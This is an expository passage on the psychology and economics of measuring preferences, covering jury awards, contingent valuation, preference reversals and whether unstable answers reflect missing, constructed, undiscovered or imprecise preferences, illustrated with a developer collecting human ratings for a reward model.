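An American jury may order a company that has acted very badly to pay *punitive damages*, a sum meant to punish it, in addition to compensating the victim. Jurors have to name the amount in dollars. In 1998 Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had 899 people eligible for jury service each read ten of 28 invented cases of injury by a faulty product. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was on a seven-point scale, another rated how severely the company deserved punishment on a similar scale, and a third set punitive damages.

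When averaged over many people, the three kinds of answer ranked the cases similarly. The rank correlation with dollars was 0.80 for outrage and 0.92 for punishment. Individual answers agreed less. Kahneman and colleagues divide the variation in the answers into differences between cases, differences between people, and noise. The larger the share that comes from the cases, the more people agree about which companies behaved worst.

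| Kind of answer | Share due to the cases, raw answers | Share due to the cases, after ranking each person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, seven-point scale | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment, seven-point scale | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages, dollars | 6% | 51% |

The raw dollar awards hardly depended on the case. When the researchers ranked each person's awards from smallest to largest, the ranks gave about as much information about the cases as the ratings did. So the jurors agreed fairly well about the cases but disagreed about how much money went with a given degree of anger.

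Kahneman and his co-authors explain this with a comparison from the study of the senses. A researcher studying loudness can play one tone, tell people to call it 10, and ask them to number other tones in proportion. This reference is called a *modulus*. Without one, people still roughly agree on the ratios between tones, but one person uses numbers around 5 and another uses numbers around 500. Nobody would conclude that the second person hears louder tones. Setting punitive damages is the same task with no modulus. Suppose two jurors agree about how badly two companies behaved, and both think company B behaved three times as badly as company A. One juror might fine the companies $100,000 and $300,000, while the other fines them $2 million and $6 million, which is 20 times as much.

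These differences persist in juries. The researchers simulated juries of 12 by drawing people at random from their data and compared the juries' awards across cases. The average rank correlation between two juries was only 0.42, so a company's penalty would depend heavily on which jury it got.

Kahneman and his co-authors found few signs that the differences between jurors were meaningful, in the way that a wealthy person may sincerely offer more to save a falcon. A juror's average award had no significant connection with her demographic background or with how much weight she said she gave to malice or harm. In environmental surveys, the amounts people offer usually have little or no connection with their income. The authors admit that they cannot say how much of the variation is arbitrary. Firm size did affect dollar awards, though not outrage. People fined large firms more than small ones,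 which makes sense if the aim is to hurt the firm.

Giving people a modulus makes their answers agree but does not establish the right level. In the 1979 experiment on causes of death, the two groups agreed on the multipliers, but the experimenters had set the level by choosing the standard loss.

A scale from 0 to 100 is more like the outrage scale than like dollars. Its two ends limit how far apart ratings can be, and the results on punitive damages suggest that raters will agree more on a score than on a price. But the ends are useful as references only if raters know what they stand for. One rater may reserve 100 for the best imaginable wetland, another for the best imaginable use of the quarry, and a third for a plan with no obvious faults, so their units will differ. The developer can remove differences in zero and unit by turning each rater's scores into ranks, as the researchers did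 with the awards. Ranks keep the order of the plans but don't show how much better one is than another.

### Scoring one thing or comparing two

The remaining term in the formula, v, is how strongly the rater feels about the wetland compared with something else. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed how much the choice of comparison can matter. He asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some saw one of the two below, and others saw both.

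| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

People who saw only the smaller dictionary offered more than people who saw only the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number doesn't help them much, but everybody knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who see both dictionaries can tell that B has twice as many entries as A, and the torn cover then looks trivial. Hsee's *evaluability* hypothesis is that an attribute that is hard to judge on its own has little effect when options are valued separately but may dominate when they are compared.

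Ariely and colleagues mention a similar result about politicians. One candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged only one of them thought better of the candidate with 1,000 jobs, but people who saw both preferred the one with 5,000.

Kahneman and colleagues found that people's valuations also depend on what they compare a case with. Someone who judges a single case compares it, usually without noticing, with others of the same kind, just as she would call an eagle big and a small car small. They gave some people the case of a child badly hurt because of a faulty safety cap, others a case of business fraud, and others both. Among people who saw only one case, the median punitive award was $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among people who saw both, 75 per cent awarded more for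 the injury, and the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. The fraud seemed serious compared with other frauds, but less serious compared with an injury to a child.

The same happened when one option was an environmental problem and the other a public health problem. Across seven such pairs, when people priced each problem on its own, 41 per cent of those who stated different amounts would pay more for the health problem. When people had to give up one of the two projects, 66 per cent kept the health project. There was no such shift when both problems came from the same category. This adds to the causes of preference reversals that the gambles revealed, because people compare two things directly when they choose between them but usually consider them one at a time when they price them.

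People may use words such as "important" relative to a category, but Kahneman and his co-authors argue that they do not use dollars that way. A person asked for the length of an eagle in metres gives the same answer whether she has been thinking about birds or cars. On their view, if a comparison changes her answer in dollars, it has changed her valuation and not just her language. This has some force, but their own evidence that dollar answers have no modulus weakens it. If people make up the conversion from feeling to dollars as they go, a second case could change the conversion as well as the feeling.

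This matters for how a developer collects ratings. Suppose the page says that the engineered wetland would remove 90 per cent of the metals. Few raters know whether that is good, but they can all see that an untried animal might escape, so the wetland may get a middling score when rated on its own. If the next page describes an ordinary wetland that removes 40 per cent, raters can see that 90 per cent is much better, and they may prefer the engineered wetland.

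Kahneman and his co-authors lean towards comparison because it takes more considerations into account, but they add that the comparisons should be broad and chosen impartially. A developer who always shows two plans for wetlands will never learn how raters would compare a wetland with a playing field. Separate judgement also has some merit, since the town will build only one plan and the people who walk past it every day won't see the alternative.

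### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Governments sometimes need a price for things that nobody buys, such as a clean bay or the survival of a species. In *contingent valuation*, a survey describes a change to one of these things and asks people how much they would pay for that change. Economists multiply the average answer by the number of households to get a total, which courts have used to decide what a polluter owes.

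In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. Economists call this insensitivity to *scope*, the amount of the good that a survey offers.

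Results from different surveys are easier to compare with a formula in which payment is proportional to the size of the good raised to a power k. If k is 1, people pay twice as much for twice the amount, and if k is 0, they pay the same for any amount. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, and Kahneman and colleagues report figures that can be used to calculate k.

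| What people priced | Increase in size | Increase in price | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrating birds saved | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected, open question | 57 times | 1.6 times | 0.11 |
| Wilderness areas protected, yes-or-no question | 57 times | 1.3 times | 0.07 |
| Deaths from chlorinated water prevented | About 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |
| Unpleasant sound, first price only | 6 times | 1.4 times | 0.17 |
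| Unpleasant sound, everyone pricing all lengths | 6 times | 2.3 times | 0.47 |

The last two rows, from experiments by Ariely and colleagues, show the same insensitivity in people's first answers, but much less when a person prices several sizes in turn.

An economist need not expect k to be 1, because the second lake that a town cleans may matter less to people than the first. But if that is the reason, what people would pay for two goods together should still equal what they would pay for the first, plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first. This is the *add-up test*. Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard applied it in 1993 to logging in three wilderness areas of similar size. People would pay little or no more to protect all three areas than to protect one. Yet those who learned that one area was already safe would pay as much for the next as others would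 pay for the first. By the add-up test, people should therefore have been willing to pay three times as much for all three areas as for one.

Large sums of money depended on the dispute. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, American law seemed likely to make polluters pay for losses to people who would never visit the coast, and surveys were the only way to measure such losses. In 1992 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which reported in January 1993. The panel accepted that careful surveys could give a court a starting point, but it wanted their results to show adequate sensitivity to scope. It recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a stated price, as in a referendum, because people are used to such choices.

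The advice about voting has not held up well. In the survey of wilderness areas that Baron cites, the yes-or-no question made people less sensitive to size, and they would pay more to protect one area than three areas that included it. Kahneman and his co-authors add that referendum questions produce higher valuations than open questions do, and they suspect anchoring is the reason. Someone asked whether she would pay $60 has a possible answer in mind before she has thought of her own.

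Diamond and Hausman concluded in 1994 that the surveys did not measure economic preferences and that governments should not use them to assess damage. Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and other defenders blamed poor technique. Their criticism had some merit for the bird survey. Respondents had been told that the birds amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and could reasonably have taken all three as "hardly any". Carson and his colleagues also produced surveys in which people offered more money when the damage was greater. In one, on pesticide in Los Angeles Harbor, people offered more when the damage affected two kinds of bird and two kinds of fish than when it affected only the fish. Kahneman and his co-authors objected that the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, while the fish were obscure. People might care more about eagles,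 and might have offered as much for the eagles alone.

Carson was also among the economists who valued the damage from the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in a study published in *Science* in 2017. One version of their survey described oiled marshes, dead birds and lost trips to the coast. Another added injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent the longer one. The higher figure came to $17.2 billion for the whole country. The survey therefore passes the simple scope test, that more damage should bring a higher price. But the objection to the harbour survey applies here too, since the longer list includes dolphins and sea turtles. The researchers also didn't run the add-up test, which would have required asking another group what they would pay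 to prevent the extra injuries if the others had already been prevented. Surveys often pass the simple test but have seldom passed the add-up test.

Researchers disagree about why size affects people's answers so little. One explanation, which Baron reviews, is that people treat the question as a request for charity and give what they can spare regardless of the size of the problem. He and Joshua Greene told people that the size of the programme was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their share of the cost. This should have removed any thought of charity, but it made people no more sensitive to size. People may instead pay for the good feeling of taking part, but ratings of a problem's importance, which involve no giving, are also insensitive to size. Baron thinks people respond to the importance of the kind of good and overlook the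 amount.

Kahneman and his co-authors argue that an answer in dollars expresses an *attitude*, a feeling for or against something, and that people base this feeling on a typical example. Someone who reads about the ponds imagines one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. On this account, better surveys will not solve the problem, because it comes from how people judge things in general. Similarly, people judge a painful medical procedure by a typical moment and neglect how long it lasted.

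In their account, size can affect people's answers when they notice it and can tell whether it is large. In an unpublished study, Kahneman and Ilana Ritov told people about falls in the populations of various species, some appealing and some not. Each person saw several falls of different sizes. Both the appeal of the species and the size of the fall affected the answers, but a bigger fall added about the same amount for every species. If people had been multiplying the value of an animal by the number lost, a bigger fall would have added more for dolphins than for an animal that few people like.

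Baron thinks that people have some ultimate standards but fall back on guesses and rules of thumb because they lack the information to apply them, and that it is too early to give up on measuring their values. Some methods check people's answers against each other. For example, a person who values a treatment at $50 or at two hours of her time should value an hour at about $25. Advocates of these methods say that people who notice an inconsistency can resolve it by thinking. Such checks belong with the structured methods for helping people build a value step by step.

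If the attitude account is right, the rater's 72 is mostly a response to a mental picture of clear water, reeds and perhaps a small animal. A wetland ten times the size would give her the same picture and about the same score. She may be using the scale reasonably, since a score from 0 to 100 can measure quality rather than quantity. But the developer will use her score to train a reward model that treats it as the worth of the whole outcome. If he showed her wetlands of several sizes in a row, she would probably score the larger ones higher. But she would be paying attention to size because he had varied it, and she would have paid attention to the number of species if he had varied that instead.

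## Whether unstable answers show a missing, built, undiscovered or imprecise preference

Suppose the developer asks the rater about the engineered wetland again a month later. She has learned nothing new and has forgotten her first answer, and she scores it 55 instead of 72. Experiments on prices, wording and anchors make such a change unsurprising, but researchers interpret it in four ways.

She may have no opinion about wetlands of this kind and have named a number because someone asked for one. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*, and the political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that they are common. She may instead have constructed a new preference each time, which is the view of Slovic and of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who study how people switch between mental shortcuts as a decision changes. Or she may have a stable preference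 she has not yet discovered, as someone may be sure she dislikes celeriac until she tastes it. The economist Charles Plott called this a discovered preference. Or her preference may be imprecise, placing the score only between, say, 50 and 75, in which case both answers are acceptable to her. The economists David Butler and Graham Loomes defend this view.

What the developer should do depends on why a person's answers are unstable. If she has no preference, he should discard her answers. If his question helps to build her answer, he should choose the question carefully. If her preference is undiscovered, he should give her experience and trust her later answers more than her early ones. If it is imprecise, he should record the range.

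### Answers from people without an opinion

Converse's 1964 evidence came from interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On issues like this, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If a share s of people hold a firm opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who repeat their answer is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 0.65 gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would have had no opinion.

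The timing of the changes was more informative. If people were gradually changing their minds and answers two years apart correlated at 0.3, answers four years apart should correlate at about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. On the question about power and housing, the four-year correlation was about as high as the two-year ones. Converse concluded that a minority never changed their minds and that the rest answered as if at random each time.

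Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and blamed the questions. He assumed that everyone has an opinion and that vague questions record it with error. On that assumption, the correlations will be low but will not fall as the years pass. After allowing for this error, Achen estimated that people's underlying opinions were very stable. Unreliable questions therefore explain at least part of what Converse found. It is hard to say how much, because the same correlations would appear whether most people were guessing or everyone had a view that the questions measured poorly.

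Another way to look for non-attitudes is to let people say that they have no opinion. Around 1980 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about an obscure farm-trade bill. About 30 per cent gave an opinion when simply asked for one, but about 10 per cent did when first asked whether they had one. So some people produce opinions on request. But in 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported, from a series of survey experiments, that offering a "no opinion" option did not make the remaining answers more reliable. People were also more likely to choose the option late in a long questionnaire, as they would if they were saving effort. Some of those who said they had no opinion probably had one and did not want to work it out.

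This also matters when people compare AI outputs. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, but could not tell from that answer whether someone lacked a view or was just tired.

### Preferences that people build for the decision

A preference that people build to settle a decision might last, or it might fade once the decision is over. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this with 28 students in Los Angeles, who imagined that they were about to graduate and were waiting for job offers. The students rated the desirability of various job features from −5 to 5, then chose between an offer with a better salary and more holiday and one with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the same features again right after choosing, and a third time a week later. In a second experiment, 82 students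 considered two pairs of offers and gave their last ratings about 10 to 15 minutes after choosing.

The researchers combined each student's ratings into one score for how strongly they favoured the job that the student chose.

| Choice | Before choosing | Just after choosing | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (a week later) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Second experiment, first pair | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
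| Second experiment, second pair | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Students came to like the good features of their chosen job more and to mind its drawbacks less, but most later returned to their original views. In the second experiment, the group that took the higher salary along with a long commute and a cubicle did not. The result is weaker because the first experiment was small, nobody had anything at stake, and only the middle questionnaire named the companies. The importance that students in the first experiment gave to their chosen job's drawbacks also fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale up to 8, and had recovered only to 4.75 after a week.

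The study supports a modest version of construction. On average, students already leaned towards the job they went on to choose, and choosing it exaggerated that lean. Simon and colleagues think the exaggeration makes a hard choice feel easy but can leave the chooser disappointed when it wears off. If a rater picks one wetland over another and then immediately scores how much better it is, the score may therefore overstate her preference. Simon and colleagues also expect shifts to last longer when a decision involves features that are new to the person.

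In 2008 Itamar Simonson, who had produced well-known evidence that people construct preferences, argued that his colleagues had taken the idea too far. In his view, they designed experiments that made preferences look as unstable as possible and measured only what people chose on the spot, so they overlooked "inherent preferences", lasting dispositions that exist before anything brings them out. One of his examples was a pillow he liked at once, which he interpreted as the awakening of a preference he already had.

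Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply in the same journal issue, but they doubt that people have lasting preferences for particular products they have never encountered. Before Nintendo sold a games console with a motion-sensitive remote, nobody had a preference for such a remote, but some people may already have wanted games to feel lifelike. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a taste for sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first trying both. Similarly, the rater could have a lasting concern for clean water but no attitude to this filter feeder.

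They suggest combining the two kinds of preference, and cite a formula from Tversky and Simonson as one way to do it:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value a person gives to option x in any setting, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to that value, and θ is the weight of that addition. Suppose that for one person v is 3 for the engineered wetland and 2.5 for the ordinary one, and that with a particular set of options g is 1 for the ordinary wetland and 0 for the engineered one. She prefers the ordinary wetland if θ is above 0.5 and the engineered one if it is below.

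Kivetz and colleagues also point out that many demonstrations of construction depend on a lasting preference. For example, people choose an option more often when an experimenter adds a decoy, another option that is plainly worse than it. The decoy can have this effect only if they already know which features count as better. Against Simonson, they concede that it is hard to test whether a disposition or the setting produced a given choice. Something in the shop may have made him like the pillow. Some researchers on the other side had also accepted that dispositions exist. Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne wrote in 1998 that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. The two sides disagree about how much of an ordinary choice dispositions and the setting each explain, and the answer is likely to differ between tea and wetlands.

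### Preferences that people have yet to discover

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He held that people already have coherent preferences but come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice". On this view, preference reversals are mistakes people make when a task is unfamiliar. With good incentives and enough experience, they settle on choices that express their preferences.

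*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts Kahneman's 1996 objection that Plott used psychology only to explain departures from rational choice, as if rational choice itself needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studies only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, but the same cue helps them judge distance correctly on a clear day. This is a fair complaint about method, but it does not settle whether experience removes reversals.

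Losing money does remove preference reversals. In 1990 Chu and Chu put people who reversed through a money pump. These people soon became consistent and stayed so on new pairs of bets. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that the effect carried over to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered their prices for the long shot. They may have discovered what it was worth to them, or they may have learned that pricing it high leads to losses. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, add that people seldom meet a money pump outside laboratories except in a confidence trick, and ask what effect ordinary trading has.

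An ordinary market corrects mistakes much more gently. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a seller, but she asks £5. If the market price is £4, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is £2, she would not have sold at £3 either, so her mistake costs her nothing and she learns nothing. Markets therefore mainly correct people when the market price falls between the price they state and what the bet is worth to them.

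They may also do something quite different. In 2003 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, proposed that people with vague preferences treat the last market price as a hint and move towards it, even when it carries no information about what the good is worth to them. They called this *shaping*. A simple version of it is

b_t = b_{t−1} + θ × (p_{t−1} − b_{t−1})

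where b is the price a person names, p is the market price, t is the round, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how far she moves.

Shaping can make it look as if people are discovering their preferences. Many experiments used auctions in which the seller with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest asking price. Suppose five people ask $3, $4, $6, $8 and $10 for the long shot, so the market price is $4. If everyone moves halfway to it, they next ask $3.50, $4, $5, $6 and $7, and the middle price falls from $6 to $5. Asking prices for the safe bet hardly move because they start close together, since nobody can sensibly ask more than its $4 prize. People then price the long shot above the safe bet less often, so reversals become rarer even though nobody has discovered a preference. This could explain part of an earlier finding by James Cox and Grether that repeated selling auctions reduced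 reversals, since their participants' asking prices did follow the market price.

Loomes and his co-authors removed this bias by making the middle price the market price. Shaping then pulls people's prices together without moving the middle price. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven, which bought and sold two bets in six rounds each. The safe bet gave a 0.81 chance of £4 and the long shot a 0.19 chance of £18. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

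| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 among sellers and from 49 to 53 among buyers. Experience did correct the usual gap between what people demand to give up a good and the lower amount they would pay for it. After six rounds, the difference between market prices in the selling and buying auctions was no longer statistically significant. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, strengthens that part of Plott's case. Earlier studies had found a smaller gap among experienced traders, who might have differed from other people to begin with. List gave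 people market experience in a field experiment and found that it could remove the gap.

The students in the 2007 experiment practised trading bets but did not see any bet played until the end. A defender of Plott could say that they learned about auctions but not what the bets were like. In *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) gave 200 students direct experience of what they were valuing by having them taste a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. In each of six rounds they stated how much money they would need to drink 60 millilitres of it, and those who asked for less than the middle price drank it on the spot. The students were randomly assigned to 32 separate markets.

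Differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in prices in the first round and 57 per cent in the sixth, while prices within each market became more alike. If the students were discovering a real dislike of vinegar, average prices should have stayed similar across markets, since the markets contained similar people. The results fit shaping instead, and are strong evidence that the price a student asked for depended on which market she was in. Tufano also tried to influence first-round prices with anchors but found no significant effect. He suspects this was because students answered thirty yes-or-no questions about prices instead of naming one.

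*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found little sign that people followed market prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad outcome. Moderate market experience removed the usual reversal, but further experience encouraged the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet. Lower bids after bad outcomes could explain this if losing a bet counts as a bad outcome, because the long shot usually loses. The pattern does not look like people closing in on a coherent preference, because that process should not create a new inconsistency.

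Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues (2011) disagreed about whether experimenters should announce market prices, so they designed a test together, reported in *Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation*. In Athens, 71 students chose between bets and then bid on them over ten rounds, and only some of them saw the market price after each round. Preference reversals, in which a student chose one bet but bid more for the other, generally became rarer with repetition. Students who saw prices reversed more often in the early rounds, but by the tenth round the groups did not differ significantly. Practice seems to have reduced reversals without any help from the announced prices.

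Corrigan and his co-authors also list reasons why bids might follow prices:

- People may think that other bidders know something about the good.
- The price may work as an anchor.
- People with no chance of winning may stop trying.
- People may be learning that bidding low gains them nothing.
- They may simply enjoy winning.

An experimenter who sees only that bids follow prices cannot tell whether the first or the last bid is the best guide to what the good is worth to people. It is the last bid if they are learning, but the first if the cause is anchoring, boredom or love of winning.

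### Learning one's own tastes

All these experiments leave open whether people had a preference to discover. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, instead gave people preferences, hid them, and measured how much people found out. In an online game, 646 participants spent a small budget in each round on invented fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess of it until they bought one unit and the software showed them the true value. Bread, worth 65 points, was always on sale. Some people played 10 rounds and others 20.

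Participants often contradicted their earlier choices, but did so less as the game went on, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. In this game there certainly were preferences to discover. But people also stopped exploring. Among those who played 20 rounds, three-quarters tried nothing new in the last five, and 42 per cent had still not found every fruit that was better than bread. People also became too pessimistic, because they bought the fruits they overrated and learned their value, but avoided the ones they underrated. In the last of the 20 rounds, they undervalued the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points on average.

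Delaney and colleagues conclude that stable choices do not prove that people know their preferences, since anyone who stops trying new things will look consistent. Their game cannot show that real tastes are like its hidden values, because the experimenters assigned those values. It does show that even someone with definite tastes may never learn them all.

### A range of acceptable answers

The woman in the earlier example chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. She might consider any price from $3.60 to $3.90 right for the safe bet, and any price from $3 to $6 right for the long shot. These ranges are invented, but the second should be wider because the long shot's $16 prize leaves more room for sensible answers. Since the ranges overlap, she would have no definite preference and would pick each bet half the time when she had to choose.

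Now she names a price at random from each range. Her price for the safe bet averages $3.75. Three-quarters of the long shot's range lies above that, so she prices the long shot higher 75 per cent of the time. If her choice and her prices are independent, she makes the usual reversal 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of the time, and the opposite one 12.5 per cent. A seller who hopes for a good deal may answer from the upper half of each range, and a cautious buyer from the lower half.

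| Where her prices come from | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the range | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Upper half (selling) | 50% | 0% |
| Lower half (buying) | 27.5% | 22.5% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also made the usual reversal more often than the opposite one, and by a wider margin when they named selling prices. The invented ranges produce this pattern even if the weight she gives to money and chance stays the same. But ranges chosen to fit the pattern can easily produce it, so testing the idea requires an independent measure of how wide a person's range is.

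Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to provide one. They measured how imprecise people's preferences were and examined how far this could explain reversals. Their model predicted the usual reversals and also reversals in the opposite direction, one of which apparently nobody had reported before, and their experiment found both. In the later *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, they argue that the same model also covers departures from two parts of expected utility theory, independence (the axiom that came up with the Becker procedure) and betweenness (the rule that a gamble between two options should rank between them). If one simple model explains all these effects, it has an advantage over theories that need a separate mechanism for each.

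The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measure something similar, *cognitive uncertainty*, which is a person's doubt about whether her answer is the best one for her. In experiments published in 2023, people priced lotteries and then said, as a percentage, how sure they were that each lottery was worth about that much to them. Those who were less sure responded less to the odds. They priced unlikely prizes too high and likely ones too low, as if they started from a middling answer and did not move far enough from it. Together, these two errors would produce a preference reversal.

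In a 2024 follow-up, Enke, Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang ran more than 30 experiments on subjects from saving and taxes to forecasting. In 93 per cent of them, people who felt less certain responded less to the facts that should have mattered. If raters behave the same way, an unsure rater will give a good wetland and a bad one closer scores than a confident rater would, and a developer may mistake her doubt for a moderate opinion.

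Butler and Loomes's imprecision differs slightly from Enke and Graeber's uncertainty. A person may doubt her answer because her preference covers a range, and she may then think for a week and still find $3 and $6 equally acceptable. Or she may doubt it because she has an exact preference but cannot work out what it implies. Her preference is then undiscovered, and careful thought should reduce her doubt.

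### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ most clearly in what they lead one to expect when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Asking again | Practice with feedback | A "no opinion" option | A different format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing (non-attitude) | Answers vary as if at random | People follow whatever cue they get | Many take it, and the remaining answers become steadier | Answers change without a lasting pattern |
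| Constructed | Answers match if the same thoughts come to mind | Answers settle where the feedback leads | Few take it, because they can build an answer | Answers shift in a predictable direction |
| Undiscovered | Answers improve only if she has learned something | Different groups arrive at the same answers | Fewer take it as they gain experience | Formats come to agree with experience |
| Imprecise | Answers vary within a range | Answers move towards the cue but stay within the range | People take it when the ranges overlap | Formats disagree only when the ranges overlap |

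Researchers have tested the predictions in the feedback column most thoroughly, and the results go against the general form of Plott's hypothesis. The gap between buying and selling prices shrinks with experience, as he would expect, but reversals shrink only sometimes, and prices in Tufano's markets moved apart when they should have stayed together. Drift towards a market price fits the other three explanations about equally well, since the price could influence people whose preferences are vague, absent or half-built. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden attribute this shaping to preferences that are "imprecise or not fully articulated". To tell the three explanations apart, an experimenter would need to measure each person's range of values before the first round, then see whether the market price can pull anyone's valuation outside that range.

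Asking again does not show which explanation is right either. Answers that change at random are consistent with having no opinion, a bad question or a preference that spans a wide range, and steady answers fit both a stored preference and one built the same way each time. Construction best explains the ratings of Simon's students, because they moved toward the decision and then back, which random answers would not do. But most of the students returned to their starting point, which also suggests, as Simonson would say, that they already had some preference before the decision.

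The "no opinion" column lists hardly any tests outside surveys. In the 2007 auctions, the program asked every student for a price on every bet, so a student without a view had to make up a price. The survey evidence is also ambiguous, because tired people and people without an opinion both choose "no opinion".

Another test is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman described doing this with a pair of questions about a theatre trip. In one, people have lost their ticket, and in the other they have lost some cash. Those who first refused to replace the ticket often decided to buy when they reached the cash question. Those who got the cash question first went on buying when asked about the ticket. Kahneman took this as a sign that people recognise the decision to buy as their own. In the disease problem, people who saw that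 they had answered the two versions differently were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer to them. He concluded that a person's true self, as he put it, has no answer to some problems. Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult, and thinks their views about which answer is really theirs may also depend on the context. The observations were informal, but they suggest that one person may have a preference to discover on one matter and none on another.

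Even where Plott is right, his hypothesis helps little with the wetland. People discover a preference by trying something, seeing how they like it and trying again, and the town will build this wetland once, if at all. Delaney and her colleagues found that people were about 11 percentage points more likely to try a fruit during the game if it was on sale in half the rounds rather than a quarter. The rater cannot try the wetland before she scores it, though she can still reflect, which is half of what Plott thought people needed. Scoring hundreds of other plans would give her practice with the scale, but it would not tell her how she would feel about living beside this wetland.

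## Kinds of novelty and how people value what they have never met

The rater has never encountered this wetland, but she has walked past reeds, smelled stagnant ponds and read about fish escaping from farms. How much these memories help her depends on what is new about the wetland. Suppose her standards work like a rule, f, that takes the facts about an outcome, x, and returns how good she considers it, f(x). An outcome can then be unprecedented for her in three ways.

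- In a *new combination*, she knows the facts in x and has judged each feature before, but never all of them together.
- With *unknown consequences*, she does not know x, because she cannot tell what the outcome will be like or what it will lead to.
- With a *missing standard*, she knows x, but f gives no definite answer for it.

A person facing a new combination has to work out its value, f(x), and a person facing unknown consequences lacks some of the facts she needs to do so. In both cases f(x) exists, and she can get it right or wrong. Its existence is in doubt only when she has no standard for valuing the outcome.

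### New combinations

A simpler plan for the quarry might use common reeds, an ordinary moss and freshwater mussels. Nobody has put these three together in a quarry before, but the rater knows and likes each of them, so she can probably say what she thinks of the plan after a moment's thought.

In *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories* (2013), Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied what happens in the brain during that moment. They scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers chose between foods, such as tea jelly, that they had never eaten but whose ingredients they knew. The method relied on brain cells responding less to something they have just responded to. If imagining tea jelly calls up the memory of tea, a picture of tea shown straight afterwards should produce a weaker response than it otherwise would.

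The researchers found this weakening in the hippocampus, which is central to memory, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people judge what things are worth. They concluded that people imagine a new food by recalling its known parts at the same time. The two ingredients also became briefly linked in the brain, as if the volunteers had already come across them together.

So the volunteers worked out their valuations during the task, but from memories they already had. The scans cannot show whether the volunteers would have enjoyed the jelly as much as they expected, or whether their preferences would have been the same when they set prices as when they made choices.

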